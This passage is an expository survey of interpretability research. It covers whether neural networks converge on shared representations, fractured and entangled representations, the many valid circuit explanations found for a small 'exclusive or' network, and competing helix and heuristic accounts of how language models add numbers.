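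To correct both, they shuffled the captions among the pictures so that each picture had the wrong one, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If that cut-off is 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between each measure of similarity and how capable the language model is:

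| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) | Similarities between all the items at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The networks' representations became increasingly similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. Huh and colleagues' main measurement still holds after the correction, because it was based on neighbours, and they had themselves found only a weak trend with CKA. But the correction removes most of the support for a shared overall geometry. The image classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues are consistent with the weaker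 hypothesis, because cars and trucks were neighbours in every retraining while other groups changed places.

Others object to what Huh and colleagues conclude from the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different sources align, but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection is partly about wording, since one could restate the hypothesis as convergence to one way of encoding the distribution.

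*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer, based on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain state occurs when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark. We need a way to decide whether the state represents horses, with occasional errors, or "horses or cows in the dark", with none. Correlations cannot decide this, because the state correlates better with "horses or cows in the dark" even if it represents horses. Agreement among many networks does not help either, since they may all respond to the same mixture. Networks can also agree on errors in shared data. If ten nuclear networks learn from a table in which physicists have estimated some of the values, all ten can reproduce any wrong estimates.

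*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists shared representations among the universal behaviours that a theory of training should explain. Such a theory could help with the objection if it predicted which shared features come from the training method and which from the data.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) dispute the belief that representations improve as networks grow. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network stores one piece of information as several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

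Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained others in the usual way to draw the same pictures. Each neuron's activation across the picture is also a picture, so anyone can see what that neuron contributes. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had orderly parts while the trained ones were disorganised.

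In an invented example, two networks draw the same face, with edges 3 units to the left and right of the centre. The first stores the number 3 once and uses it for both edges, while the second stores it twice, so only the first contains the fact that faces are symmetrical. If you change a stored 3 to 4, the first network draws a wider face and the second draws a lopsided one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as two representations that agree on every observation but disagree under intervention.

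The two hypotheses conflict less than their names suggest. Huh and colleagues do not predict convergence for narrow tasks such as drawing one picture. Two networks can also represent the same inputs as similar even if one of them stores the same fact in several places. We cannot infer from the drawing networks how fractured large networks trained on many tasks are, but they do show that a perfect output does not imply an orderly internal representation.

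### Many explanations for one small network

The problem that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated with "exclusive or" remains even with one network and a fixed representation. They tested the two main ways of finding an explanation.

In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the same answers as the whole network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which their answers differ. Researchers then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation is consistent if every gate's output matches the value that its neuron's activation represents.

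In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They replace those neurons' activations with the ones from another input, which is called activation patching, and replace the algorithm's intermediate values in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

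Méloux and colleagues required a perfect score on every test. Their tiny network still had 85 circuits with no error, and these had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, about 536 per circuit. For the second approach they tried only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 different placements in the network.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. The appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second network. Two of them differ only in the output neuron, which receives values from two others, P and Q:

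| Inputs | P | Q | "not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings would disagree only if P and Q were both 0, which never happens. An intervention that forced both to 0 could decide between them. The same appendix counts "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" as separate explanations. These place their intermediate values in the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so many people would call them one explanation in two notations. But other explanations use different neurons, so they differ by more than notation.

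As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which recalls the argument of Huh and colleagues that more tasks leave fewer solutions.

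Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, and they do not claim that language models have the same problem. But they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. If an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour and help people change it, several can be good enough. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

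### Two accounts of addition in language models

A similar question arises for language models that add ordinary numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that such models place numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and add them with a step like the Clock's. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examines some of the same models and describes a "bag of heuristics", in which each important neuron recognises a simple pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05, and the paper classes it under two heuristics, one for a pattern of digits in the result and one for a range of results.

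Both accounts can be true of the same neuron. Suppose a model places each result r on a circle of period 10, at the angle 36° × r, and a neuron receives the input cos(36° × (r − 5)) − 0.9. This input is 0.1 when r ends in 5 and negative otherwise, since even the nearest endings, 4 and 6, give only 0.81 − 0.9. If negative inputs are clipped to zero, the neuron fires only for results that end in 5. A researcher would find the heuristic "the result ends in 5" by studying this neuron alone, but a circle by studying many such neurons together. A neuron that follows a much slower wave would respond to a range of results. For example, if the wave has a period of 1,000 and is centred on 150, a neuron that fires when the wave is above 0.951 would respond only to results between 100 and 200 (if no result exceeds 1,000).

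The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can use heuristics without representing numbers on a circle. It could have ten unrelated neurons, one for each possible last digit, with nothing to place 5 between 4 and 6. Waves would still fit those neurons moderately well. A neuron that fires only for results ending in 5 is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, and the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 alone explain 56% of its variance. A moderately good fit to waves is therefore weak evidence for a helix.

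So the Clock-like and heuristic accounts are compatible as descriptions of what the neurons respond to, much as corners of a shape could account for both cosets and matrices in the group networks. But they give conflicting explanations of how the model computes the answer. The Clock-like account requires the model to compute the position of a + b on the circles before later neurons use it. On the heuristic account, neurons could respond to a and b separately, and their combined outputs could produce the answer.

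An intervention could help to separate them. If you move the representation of *a* three places along every circle and along the line, a model that adds positions should increase its answer by 3, whatever *b* is. A set of separate heuristics would do this only where the moved representation still triggers the right ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark report interventions in support of their account. It would be worth running the same intervention on an artificial model built from heuristics alone, because in the case of group operations, tests that favoured cosets gave similar results on a network that could not be using cosets.

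### Using these results to study a subject

The proof of the linear identifiability theorem shows that Lᵀf(x) is a list of logarithms of probability ratios, which anyone with the predictions can calculate without examining the network's internals. So where predictions fix a representation, it holds no information that they lack. It may still be easier to interpret. Kitouni and colleagues, for example, found a better formula by searching their network's components than by searching the energies directly. But any further structure, such as the roundness of their helix, must come from something other than the predictions, and training is the obvious candidate.

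Before interpreting a shape in the last layer, a physicist could train several networks, fit the best linear map between each pair, and keep only the structure that still matches after the fit. This check is useful even when the networks have similar accuracy, since those of Nielsen and colleagues can be almost perfectly accurate and still fail it. If the results of Gröger and colleagues carry over to scientific networks, the physicist could also trust which items are neighbours more than the distances between them. Agreement between networks trained on different kinds of measurement would be stronger evidence than agreement between networks that differ only in their random seed, because their data would share fewer errors.

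The drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about negative results. If a network predicts well and nobody can find order inside it, the subject it models may still follow a simple law that the network represents in separate pieces.

As with autoencoder features, having many explanations is less of a problem for someone studying the subject than for an auditor. Every formula that Méloux and colleagues found for "exclusive or" correctly describes it, whichever one the network uses. The choice matters when two explanations fit all the data but make different predictions elsewhere, as Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law do for planets that pull on one another. We then need a new observation to decide which is true of the planets, because we can't settle it by studying the network further.

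Even a well-supported account of how a language model adds could mislead us about addition. If a model does use a circle of period 10, the period comes from people writing numbers in base 10, and a model trained on text in base 12 might well have a circle of period 12.
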